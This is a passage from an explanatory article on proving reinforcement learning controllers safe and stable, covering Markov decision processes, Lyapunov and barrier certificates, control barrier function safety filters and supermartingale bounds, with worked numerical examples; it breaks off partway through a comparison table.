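# Correctness guarantees for reinforcement learning policies and their safety certificates

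## What does it mean for a learned policy to be correct?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The resulting controller is now often a neural network, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading its weights. Engineers who want to run such a controller near people or costly machines need more than a good average score. Researchers in control theory and formal verification (the part of computer science that proves programs correct) have therefore developed methods that produce a mathematical proof along with the controller. The proof usually rests on a certificate, a function over the system's states whose properties a separate program can check. For a long time, engineers had to design these functions by hand for each system. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan,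 2022) surveys the newer practice of training a neural network as the certificate, together with the controller. Its examples include quadrotor flight through propeller turbulence and the coordination of more than 1,000 agents.

What such a proof is worth depends on what it claims, and people use "correct" for several different claims.

### States, policies and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines how the system moves between states. A run is one sequence of states that the system can produce under that policy.

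For example, a warehouse robot might have four states: start, corridor, charger and stairwell. At the start it has two actions. The shortcut leads to the charger with probability 0.95 and to the stairwell with probability 0.05. The detour always leads to the corridor. From the corridor, the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.9, or its wheels slip and it stays put with probability 0.1. The charger and the stairwell are both final states. Arriving at the charger gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0.

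The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so earlier rewards count for more. The value function V gives the expected return from each state under the policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026, *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*). With γ = 0.9, the corridor's value v must satisfy v = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × v, so v is about 0.989. The detour takes one extra step, so its value from the start is 0.9 × 0.989, or about 0.890. The shortcut's value is 0.95. A policy that maximises expected return therefore takes the shortcut, even though it goes down the stairs one time in twenty.

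A penalty for falling can fix this, but only if it is large enough. With a reward of −1 for a fall, the shortcut scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and still narrowly beats the detour. A penalty of 1.3 would make the detour score higher, but the designer has to know that number beforehand, and it changes with the discount factor and the slipperiness of the floor.

A constrained MDP adds a cost signal and a limit, and the learner must maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost within the limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this formalism to Altman's 1999 work. If a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, the shortcut is still allowed, because runs without a fall offset runs with one in the average. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a general problem, because users normally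 choose a limit above zero and a positive average cost is incompatible with a rule that must hold in every state. A limit of zero would exclude the shortcut, since a cost that is never negative averages zero only when falls have probability zero.

### What a specification says

A specification is a precise statement of what the controlled system must do, and a policy either meets it or does not. The specification applies either to every run of the system or to the probability that a run behaves as required. Reward is a matter of degree, so a policy can earn nearly the best possible return and still break a rule that its designer considers absolute. Even a reward built from the specification does not ensure that the learned policy is correct. Abate and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning methods for such tasks may guarantee that the *optimal* policy has the best chance of meeting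 the specification. But the methods do not formally guarantee that the policy that training produces, which may not be optimal, meets the specification with any given probability, except possibly when there are finitely many states and actions.

Four kinds of specification recur in this field. Safety means that no run from an initial state ever enters a given unsafe set. Reachability means that the run enters a target set at some point. Reach-avoid combines them: the run reaches the target, and up to that moment it has not touched the unsafe set. (What happens after arrival is outside the definition, so a robot that reaches its charger and then rolls down the stairs has satisfied reach-avoid.)

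Stability is defined relative to a goal point, and some definitions are stronger than others. A system is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, for any chosen distance, it stays within that distance of the goal whenever it starts close enough. Dawson and colleagues call a system asymptotically stable if its distance from the goal tends to zero. Convergence alone does not imply Lyapunov stability, as they note, because a system that starts near the goal may move far away before it converges.

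Richer requirements need a formal language, usually a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in an office building that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. It is hard to write a reward function that captures all of this from the current position alone, because the right behaviour depends on which rooms the agent has already visited.

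For random systems, the specification must also state how often it has to hold. On the detour, one conceivable run slips in the corridor for ever and never reaches the charger, so "every run reaches the charger" is false. But the probability of k slips in a row is 0.1^k, which approaches 0 as k grows, so the robot reaches the charger with probability 1, or "almost surely". A weaker specification requires only some stated probability. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) requires that, from every initial state, the probability of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set be at least a chosen threshold. That probability is 0.95 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour.

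### Why simulation cannot settle it

The natural way to test a policy is to run it many times and count the failures. Lee and Kochenderfer, with Corso and other colleagues, describe three uses of simulation-based testing for systems too complex to verify formally: finding disturbances that cause a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A failure in a faithful simulator is conclusive evidence that the policy can fail, but the absence of failures is much weaker evidence that it is safe. The shortcut, which has a 5 percent chance of a fall on each run, will get through twenty trials without one about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). If a fault occurs in one run in a million, a thousand trials will miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

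After 1,000 independent successes and no failures, a tester may claim with 95 percent confidence that a policy's failure probability is below about 0.3 percent. This claim requires runs that end, so that the tester can see whether each one succeeded. A simulation that stays safe for 10,000 steps does not show that the policy is safe forever, because it could fail at the next step. For reachability, a run that has not yet reached its target may still do so later. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) explain in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that even a finite MDP has infinitely many runs, which may be arbitrarily long, so success on sampled runs cannot rule out a run that violates the specification forever.

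### Certificates as induction

A certificate applies the idea of mathematical induction to a controlled system. In a proof by induction, one shows that a property holds at the beginning and that each step preserves it. This finite argument proves that the property holds at every step, even if there are infinitely many.

Under the detour, the robot begins in the set that contains the start, the corridor and the charger. From the start it can only move to the corridor, from the corridor it can move to the charger or stay, and once at the charger it stays there. No step leads out of the set, and the stairwell is outside it. Checking one step from each of the three states therefore proves that none of the infinitely many possible runs reaches the stairwell, however long it lasts. Under the shortcut, the same check fails at the start, where one of the two possible next states is the stairwell.

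A function over states can define the set as the states where its value stays below some level. Its values can also measure progress towards a target or bound the probability of an accident. Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and supermartingale certificates differ in what they require of the function's value from one step to the next. Žikelić (2025), in slides for a talk, describes a certificate as "a locally checkable witness of correctness". "Locally" means that the check at each state involves only one step ahead.

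With only four states, a certificate is unnecessary because a few lines of algebra give the exact probabilities. Certificates are useful when the states are positions, angles and speeds that vary continuously, so that no program can list the runs or even the states. *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) builds on the observation that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. The search can use any method that works, including neural networks and guesswork, because a mistake does no harm if the checker catches it. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) gives the name "certifiable machine learning" to the general pattern in which a system outputs a result together with evidence that others can verify. The guarantee then depends on the check, which has to cover every relevant state and use the right transition probabilities.

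### Four things "the algorithm is correct" can mean

So far we have treated correctness as a property of a policy, but papers in this field also prove theorems about the algorithm that produces the policy and its certificate. Calling such an algorithm "correct" can mean any of four claims, some much stronger than others.

An algorithm is sound if everything it accepts is correct. Žikelić and colleagues prove that their method is sound in two steps. They show that any function their verifier accepts is a certificate for the policy, and that any policy with a certificate meets the reach-avoid specification with at least the chosen probability. Soundness is the property that matters most to someone standing next to a robot, but it is easy to achieve on its own, because an algorithm that rejects everything is sound.

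Termination means that the algorithm always finishes. The method of Žikelić and colleagues does so because it alternates training and checking only until the verifier accepts or a time limit expires. If time runs out, it returns "Unknown", which does not establish whether the policy is correct. In one experiment, they trained policies only briefly and then searched for a certificate with the policy held fixed. The search failed on all three test systems. When the algorithm could also adjust the policy, it certified reach-avoid probabilities of 96.7 percent on a simple two-dimensional system and 80.9 percent on a collision-avoidance task, but failed again on an inverted pendulum. They conclude that reward training alone was not enough and that the policies needed correction. That is plausible, but the search could also have failed because a policy was adequate and its certificate was hard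 to find.

Completeness can mean that a certificate *exists* whenever the specification holds, or that the algorithm *finds* a certificate whenever one exists. Akshay and colleagues prove the first kind for finite MDPs and almost-sure reachability, using a ranking supermartingale, a nonnegative function that falls by a fixed amount on average at every state outside the target. Such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from *every* state. Under the detour, the warehouse robot reaches the charger almost surely from the start, but the full four-state model has no ranking supermartingale because nothing leads out of the stairwell. If the model is restricted to the states the robot can actually visit, a certificate exists, but training a neural network may not find it.

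The fourth claim concerns data. The arguments above all use the transition probabilities, but in many applications these are unknown, and the learner can only try actions and record what happens. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) notes that without a model or further assumptions about the dynamics, one cannot guarantee that a certificate is correct at every state. The most one can hope for is an algorithm that succeeds with high probability from a limited number of samples. Akshay and colleagues make this exact by requiring a correct certificate with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions. They show that even this is impossible without extra knowledge, because a transition on which the proof depends may be too rare to appear in the data. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) analyses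 give guarantees of the same statistical form about reward. For instance, the statistical policy certificate in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far a policy's value lies below the optimum, but does not show whether the policy is safe.

### Two probabilities

These guarantees involve two kinds of probability. The run-time probability ρ describes randomness in the running system, such as wheel slip or wind, and means that the specification holds in at least a fraction ρ of runs. The data confidence 1 − δ describes randomness in the samples from which the algorithm learned, and means that with probability at least 1 − δ they were representative enough for the stated guarantee to be true. When the dynamics are fully known, as Žikelić and colleagues assume, δ is zero and only ρ remains. Akshay and colleagues consider the reverse case, where the specification requires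 ρ = 1 and the only uncertainty is the one measured by δ.

Suppose that δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.999. Before anyone collects data, the chance that the samples will produce a false guarantee is at most 0.01. If the guarantee is true, the chance that a given run fails is at most 0.001. The chance that the guarantee is false or the run fails is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011.

The sum is convenient, but it combines two different kinds of risk. A failure at run time affects a single run, and ρ = 0.999 allows one failure per thousand runs on average. If the data collected before deployment are misleading, however, every run relies on a guarantee that may be false. More samples can reduce δ, but they cannot reduce randomness in the environment, such as that caused by a slippery floor.

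It also matters that ρ covers a whole run. Some earlier methods choose, with probability 1 − δ, an action that is safe in the current state with probability at least 1 − ε. Žikelić and colleagues object to these methods because the error accumulates from state to state. If each step is independently safe with probability 0.999, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe only about 37 percent of the time.

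## How do Lyapunov and barrier functions prove stability and safety?

In a system without randomness, the policy picks an action u in the current state x, and the dynamics give exactly one next state, x′, so the policy and the starting state determine the whole run. A certificate for such a system only needs its value to change in the right direction at every step, with no probabilities involved.

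A system whose state is a single number x can show how this works. Its next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the action, so without any action the state moves 20 percent further from zero at each step. Every run starts with |x| at most 2, and states with |x| at least 3 are unsafe. The policy u = −0.7x gives x′ = 0.5x, and a weaker policy, u = −0.1x, gives x′ = 1.1x.

### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion. His method uses a function V that resembles the energy of a machine with friction: it is lowest at the rest point and falls until the machine gets there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps. The goal x* must be an equilibrium, a state in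 which the system stays once it is there. Then:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V(x′) < V(x) at every state except x*.

Suppose that V and the dynamics are continuous and that a run stays in a closed, bounded region where both conditions hold. V falls at every step but cannot drop below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the run would stay among states where V is at least L, which exclude the goal. On that set, the drop V(x) − V(x′) is positive and, by continuity, has a smallest value m > 0. V would then fall by at least km after k steps and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and the run approaches the goal, the only state where V is zero.

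The function V = x² satisfies the Lyapunov decrease condition under the policy u = −0.7x, because V(x′) = 0.25x². Under u = −0.1x, V(x′) = 1.21x², so the condition fails at every state except zero.

In continuous time, the state follows a differential equation dx/dt = f(x), and the rate of change dV/dt replaces the change in V between steps. By the chain rule, dV/dt is the dot product of the gradient of V and f(x), so it can be computed at any state without knowing the trajectory through it. Dawson and colleagues give three conditions, each supporting a stronger conclusion than the last. If dV/dt is never positive, the system is stable in Lyapunov's sense. If dV/dt is negative everywhere except at the goal, the system also converges to the goal. A rate of convergence follows if there are positive constants k₁, k₂, k₃ and a such that, at distance r from the goal, V lies between k₁rᵃ and k₂rᵃ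 and dV/dt is at most −k₃rᵃ. Then dV/dt ≤ −(k₃/k₂)V, so V and r both shrink exponentially.

### Why the guarantee covers only a level set

Engineers usually check the conditions only within a bounded region, often a box, rather than over all possible states. A run that starts in the box can leave it while V is still decreasing, so these checks do not prove that every run from the box converges.

Take a state with two coordinates, the function V = x² + y² and a box that extends from −1 to 1 along each axis. A step from the corner (1, 1) to (1.2, 0) lowers V from 2 to 1.44, as required, but it ends outside the box, where the decrease has not been checked. The guarantee can instead be limited to the states with V ≤ 1, which form a disc inside the box. From any state in the disc, the next value of V is also at most 1, so the next state is in the disc too, and the check applies again. The disc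 is therefore forward invariant, which means that no run can leave it. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) makes this distinction for an inverted pendulum, where the largest level set inside the verified box is a region of attraction (a set of starting states from which every run converges), but the box itself is not.

This argument relies on the value of V at the next state, even if that state lies outside the box. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) therefore requires V to be defined at every state the system can reach in one step from the checked region. If the level set extends beyond the box and the engineer keeps only the part inside, the engineer must separately verify that the next state is in the box.

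The certified set can be much smaller than the box. The disc covers 79 percent of the square, but a ball that touches the sides of a ten-dimensional cube fills only about 0.25 percent of it. A function whose level sets fit the box better would certify more of it.

Sometimes the system's own limits make it impossible to prove convergence. Suppose the motor in the one-number example cannot deliver an action larger than 0.5 in either direction. Even at full effort, the state moves from x to 1.2x − 0.5 when x is positive, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2.5. From 2.6 the state moves to 2.62 and then keeps growing, so no choice of V can certify convergence from there.

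A numerical checker also cannot confirm the strict inequality V(x′) < V(x) very close to the goal, because both values are zero at the goal itself. One remedy is to leave a small ball around the goal out of the check. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) proves that a small enough ball, together with an invariant level set, still gives convergence to within any chosen distance of the goal. Li and colleagues use a tolerance instead. One of their sample programs accepts a function if V(x′) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. Applied repeatedly, this inequality brings V down to about 0.00001, but it does not prove that V reaches zero. The difference hardly matters for a robot arm, but calling the arm "asymptotically stable" claims slightly more than has been proved.

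### Barrier certificates

A system is safe if no run from the initial states reaches an unsafe state, even if the system never settles. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a continuous-time system stays inside a set. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the modern method of safety verification, adapting a function already used to test nonlinear models against data. The method avoids computing the set of states the system can reach, which is hard for nonlinear dynamics.

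In discrete time, a barrier certificate B must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

The proof is the same induction as for the warehouse robot. B is nonpositive at the start, and the third condition keeps it nonpositive at every step, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

In the example, B = x² − 4 is nonpositive on the initial states and at least 5 on the unsafe ones. Under u = −0.7x, any state with x² ≤ 4 gives B(x′) = 0.25x² − 4, which is at most −3, so the third condition holds. Under u = −0.1x, the condition fails at x = 2, because the next state is 2.2, where B is 0.84. The run from 2 reaches 2.93 after four steps and enters the unsafe set at 3.22 on the fifth. A four-step simulation would therefore miss the problem that the one-step check finds.

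| Policy | Next state | V = x² | B = x² − 4 | Run from x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x | 0.5x | passes | passes | converges to 0 |
| u = −0.2x | x | fails | passes | stays at 2 |
| u = −0.1x | 1.1x | fails | fails | unsafe after 5 steps |

Under the middle policy, the system is safe. It is also stable in Lyapunov's sense because V never increases, but the state does not converge to 0. Safety and convergence therefore require different conditions.

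A system that fails the check may still be safe. If a policy took the state from 2 to 2.5 and then to 0, it would fail the check with B = x² − 4, although that run is harmless. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) likewise notes that the safety property may still hold when a search for a polynomial certificate finds none.

In continuous time, Prajna and Jadbabaie's third condition requires dB/dt to be at most zero on the boundary, where B = 0. This is meant to stop B from rising through zero, but it does not always do so. For example, let dx/dt = 1, with a run that starts at x = −1 and an unsafe set where x ≥ 1, and choose B = x³. B is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero at the only point where B = 0. All three conditions hold, but the run reaches the unsafe set after two units of time. *Control Barrier Functions*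 (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) rules out such cases by requiring that the function's gradient never vanish on the boundary, and notes that an earlier paper with the same theorem did not state this requirement.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version in which B may not rise at any state. This excludes x³ in the example. Fewer functions qualify, but the search is easier because any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, and standard convex optimisation applies. Dai and colleagues describe an intermediate condition, due to Kong and others, which requires dB/dt ≤ γB for some constant γ. This implies that B(t) ≤ B(0)e^(γt), so B stays nonpositive if it starts nonpositive. If γ is negative, B may rise while the state is well inside the safe region, as long as it rises more slowly near the boundary.

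### One function for reach-avoid

The barrier function in the example is V − 4, where V is the Lyapunov function. Dawson and colleagues note that this works in general, since each level set of a Lyapunov function is forward invariant and so defines a barrier. A single function can therefore prove reach-avoid. In discrete time, it is enough to find a nonnegative function V, a level β and a decrease margin c > 0 such that:

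- V(x) ≤ β at every initial state.
- V(x) > β at every unsafe state.
- V(x′) ≤ V(x) − c at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ β.

Until the run reaches the target, V stays at or below β, so the run avoids the unsafe set. V also falls by at least c at each step and cannot become negative, so the run reaches the target in at most β/c steps. Suppose the target is |x| ≤ 0.5, with V = x² and β = 4. Under u = −0.7x, V falls by 0.75x² per step, which is more than 0.1875 everywhere outside the target. Taking c = 0.1875 gives β/c ≈ 21.3, so every run arrives within 21 steps. The slowest run takes two steps, so the certificate correctly proves arrival but greatly overestimates the time.

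Requiring the function to decrease by at least a fixed margin at each step ensures that the run reaches the target. Without this margin, the function could decrease by ever smaller amounts as the run approaches the edge of the target without ever reaching it.

However, Ames and colleagues object that combining the roles is too restrictive, because a Lyapunov function makes every smaller level set invariant, which safety does not require. A robot that could safely move anywhere in a room would have to get steadily closer to one point in it. They therefore recommend a separate safety function with weaker conditions.

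### Control barrier functions and the action filter

The certificates described so far each apply to one fixed policy. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, so a proof for an earlier version does not apply to the current one. A control barrier function avoids this problem by restricting the actions instead of certifying the policy.

Ames and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a function h is nonnegative on the safe set. They call h a control barrier function if at every state some available action satisfies

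dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the set is closed and bounded and the gradient condition holds, this requirement excludes no set that could be kept safe: whenever some controller makes the set forward invariant, h meets it.

The discrete-time version with a linear α is h(x′) ≥ (1 − s)h(x), where 0 < s ≤ 1. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − s)ᵏh(x₀) after k steps, so h never becomes negative from a safe start. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes s as a tuning parameter. At s = 1 the filter requires only that the next state be safe, and smaller values make it intervene earlier and more gently.

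An action filter enforces the condition while the system runs. If the policy proposes an action that violates it, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies the condition. If the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, as they do for many robots, the condition is a linear inequality in u, a·u ≥ b. The filter then finds the nearest allowed action by solving a small quadratic program, which minimises squared distance subject to linear constraints. With one constraint and no limit on the actions, the filter replaces a proposal p that violates the inequality with p + (b − a·p)a/|a|², the closest point on the boundary of the allowed half-space.

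For the one-number system, let h = 2 − |x|. At x = 2 with s = 1, the next state must lie between −2 and 2, so u must lie between −4.4 and −0.4. The weak policy outputs −0.2, and the filter changes this to −0.4. At x = 1.8, the same policy outputs −0.18, which leads to 1.98, so the filter doesn't change it. With s = 0.5, the next state from x = 1.8 could be at most 1.9, so the filter would change the action to −0.26.

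The filter keeps the weak policy safe but does not make it useful. From x = 1, the state climbs for eight steps, reaches 2 and stays there. A filter can also spoil a good policy. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies the unwanted resting points and endless cycles that appear when a filter is added to controllers that would otherwise bring every state to the goal. Ames and colleagues add a Lyapunov condition to the same quadratic program to encourage progress, but they let the program violate this condition with a penalty, so that safety always comes first. Dawson and colleagues warn that such a system can still deadlock if no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

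### What the filter guarantees during training

The safety proof depends only on the actions that the system executes, not on whether a trained or untrained policy proposed them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves this for MDPs, including stochastic ones in which failure must have probability zero. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment. If every episode starts in the safe set, any reinforcement learning algorithm stays in that set throughout training.

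Oh and colleagues also prove that filtering need not reduce the final reward. If a policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered environment, it is within ε of the best safe policy when it runs with the same filter. This result requires a perfect filter, one that works with the largest set in which the system can be kept safe and leaves every safe action unchanged. A filter that works with a smaller invariant set is still safe, but it may forbid actions that the best policy would use. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, they saw no violations during training and final rewards that matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learners.

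The guarantee holds only for the policy and the filter together. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) filters actions during training, adds a reward term for safe behaviour, and then deploys the policy without the filter. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. This is good evidence that the policy learned to respect the constraint, but the invariance proof no longer applies without the filter.

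An older design restricts which actions the learner can choose. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, trace the first use of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning to Perkins and colleagues. In that work, the learner only decides when to switch between controllers designed with Lyapunov functions. The safety guarantee holds for every switching policy, so the learner can experiment without losing the guarantee.

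All of these results assume a valid function and a model of the dynamics. Suppose the true system is x′ = 1.3x + u, but the filter still uses a coefficient of 1.2. At x = 2 it chooses −0.4, which would keep the state at 2 under its model, but the state moves to 2.2. As the filter keeps correcting with the wrong model, the state settles near 2.22, outside the certified set but well short of 3. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives more general conditions under which disturbances somewhat enlarge the invariant set rather than cause a complete loss of safety.

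A safety filter gives no protection if its model is bad enough. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a filter based on a learned model. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the lowest barrier value in each episode rose above zero within 20,000 training steps and stayed there. On two simulated walking tasks with a speed limit, it remained at about −7.8 and −18.8 throughout training. The paper attributes this to a large residual margin for the learned model, which left the filter inactive.

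### When no action is allowed

A control barrier function must have an allowed action at every state. If a state has none, the quadratic program has no solution there, and the filter is infeasible. Actuator limits are a common cause.

Suppose the motor can deliver at most 0.5, as before, and an engineer chooses |x| ≤ 2.8 as the safe set because it excludes every unsafe state. At x = 2.8, even full effort moves the state to 2.86, so no available action keeps it in the set. Two steps later, the state is above 3. The chosen set therefore includes states from which failure is unavoidable. The largest set in which this motor can keep the state is |x| ≤ 2.5, so the engineer has to certify that set or a smaller one.

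A filter can be infeasible even when the system can stay safe. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers an object with position p, velocity v and an acceleration u between −2 and 2. One of its five safety functions is h = p + v + 1. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, h is 0.2, so the state is safe. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes −2.8 + u ≥ −0.2. This requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the maximum of 2, so the filter has no solution. Yet if the object accelerates at 2, h falls to 0.04 and then rises again without becoming negative, so the condition was stricter than safety required.

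Mousavi and colleagues show how to prevent this for linear systems with linear safety functions. Two of the five functions limit position, which the acceleration affects only through the velocity, so the design also limits the speed towards each boundary to a chosen multiple of the remaining distance. The original multiple of 1 allows the problematic state, which is 3 units from the boundary at −1 and approaches it at 2.8. Reducing the multiple to 1/2 lowers the permitted speed there to 1.5, which excludes the state. They then use linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to prove that an allowed action exists at every remaining state if the last multiplier in each condition is at least 7/19. They can also use the test to identify cases in which no multiplier works and the engineer has to change the design.

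For nonlinear systems, Ames and colleagues suggest constructing h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking. The value of h at a state is the smallest safety margin the system would have at any future time if it began the manoeuvre immediately. Under some smoothness conditions, this h is a control barrier function, and the manoeuvre is always an allowed action. Computing h is difficult because it requires the system's whole future trajectory under the manoeuvre from every state, and the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h.

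## How do certificates bound the probability of failure in random systems?

When the dynamics are random, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and there may be no useful level set that every run stays inside. For example, a walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 10 starts at 1 and stops at either the target, 0, or the unsafe state, 10. At each step it moves down by one with probability 0.7 and up by one with probability 0.3. Nine upward moves in a row lead from 1 to 10, so any set that contains the start and that no run can leave also contains the unsafe state. A deterministic barrier certificate therefore cannot exist. But nine upward moves in a row have a probability of only about 1 in 50,000, and the walk drifts towards 0, so failure should be rare. Certificates for random systems can prove this by limiting the *average* value of a function at the next state.

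### Supermartingales and the maximal inequality

A supermartingale is a random sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … whose next value is on average no higher than its current value, whatever has happened so far:

E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₀, …, Xₜ] ≤ Xₜ,

where E[… | …] is the expected value given the history. The money of a gambler who never plays at favourable odds is an example. It can rise on any single bet, but its expected value never rises. If the two sides are always equal, the sequence is a martingale.

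A certificate applies this to the values of a function V along a run. Once the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the current state, so the condition is again local. At each state, the average of V over the possible next states must not exceed V at that state.

If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. This is the maximal inequality, also known as Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding $100.

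The proof uses a stopped sequence, which follows the original until it first reaches L and then keeps that value. The stopped sequence is still a supermartingale, so its average over all runs after t steps is at most X₀. Its value is at least L on every run that has reached L by then, and never negative on the others. If a fraction q of runs have reached L, the average is therefore at least qL, so q ≤ X₀/L. This bound holds for every t, so it also holds for the probability of *ever* reaching L.

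Suppose that a function V is nonnegative, at most 1 − ρ at the initial states and at least 1 at the unsafe ones, and that it does not increase on average from any safe state. A run can become unsafe only if V reaches at least 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens during the infinite run is at most 1 − ρ. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces barrier functions for random systems to this use of the inequality.

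### Reaching the target with probability 1

Arrival again requires a fixed decrease margin, but now only on average. A ranking supermartingale (RSM) is a nonnegative function V that satisfies

E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − c

at every state x outside the target, for some fixed margin c > 0. Researchers first used such functions to prove that computer programs with random choices terminate.

An RSM implies arrival with probability 1 because V starts at a finite value V(x₀) and never drops below zero. Over the first n steps, the expected total decrease in V is at least c times the expected number of steps that begin outside the target. This decrease cannot exceed V(x₀), so the expected number of steps outside the target is at most V(x₀)/c, however large n is. If the run had a positive probability of never arriving, that number would grow without limit as n increased and eventually exceed this bound.

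The trap at 10 rules out an RSM for the target 0, as the stairwell did for the warehouse robot. If the walk had no upper end, V(s) = s would be an RSM, since it would fall by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step on average, and the walk would reach 0 from 1 within 2.5 steps on average.

The argument proves that the average arrival time is finite, which is a stronger result than arrival with probability 1. For example, a random walk with no upper limit that moves up or down with equal probability reaches 0 with probability 1, but its average arrival time is infinite, so it has no RSM.

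### The reach-avoid bound

A reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) combines the safety argument with the arrival argument in one function. Žikelić and colleagues introduced it for the learning method described earlier. For a probability ρ below 1, a nonnegative function V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − c at every state outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1 − ρ), for some c > 0.

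(Their definition also requires the fall at states where V equals 1/(1 − ρ), but the proof does not use it.) The deterministic version used a single level β to separate the initial states from the unsafe ones, while this version uses two levels, and the ratio between them determines the certified probability.

To derive the bound, we stop each run as soon as it reaches the target or V reaches L = 1/(1 − ρ). Until then, V falls by at least c per step on average, so by the RSM argument the run stops with probability 1, after at most 1/c steps on average. By the maximal inequality, V reaches L with probability at most 1/L = 1 − ρ. So with probability at least ρ, the run reaches the target before V reaches L. Such a run never enters an unsafe state, because V is at least L at every unsafe state.

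For the walk, take V(s) = 2^(s−1). A downward move halves V and an upward move doubles it, so

E[V(s′)] = 0.7 × V(s)/2 + 0.3 × 2V(s) = 0.95 V(s).

Outside the target, V is at least 1, so a 5 percent fall is at least 0.05, and c = 0.05 works. V is 1 at the start and 512 at the unsafe state. Setting 1/(1 − ρ) = 512 gives ρ = 1 − 1/512, or about 0.998. The certificate proves that, with at least this probability, the walk reaches 0 without touching 10.

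A RASM cannot prove that a system avoids an unsafe set with probability 1, because the upper level would be infinite at ρ = 1. For the warehouse robot's detour, where the robot cannot reach the stairwell, the right proof combines an invariant set with an RSM.

### Why the bound is loose

The true probability of success in this example is about 0.9997. The certificate bounds the probability of failure at about 0.00195, seven times the true value of 0.00028. The bound is sound, because the true probability of failure never exceeds it, but it is loose.

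The maximal inequality is exact only if the expected value of V stays constant until the run stops, and V ends at zero on every successful run and at exactly L on every failed one. V(s) = 2^(s−1) does not meet these conditions, because its expected value falls by 5 percent at each step and it still equals 0.5 at the target. Other functions give tighter bounds. The table compares four RASMs for the same walk, all equal to 1 at the start. The last row uses h(s) = ((7/3)^s − 1)/(4/3), which is zero at the target and has a constant expected value from step to step.

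| V(s) | Average fall per step | V(10) | Certified chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.4 | 10 | at most 1 in 10 |
| 2^(s−1) | at least 0.05 | 512 | at most 1 in 512 |
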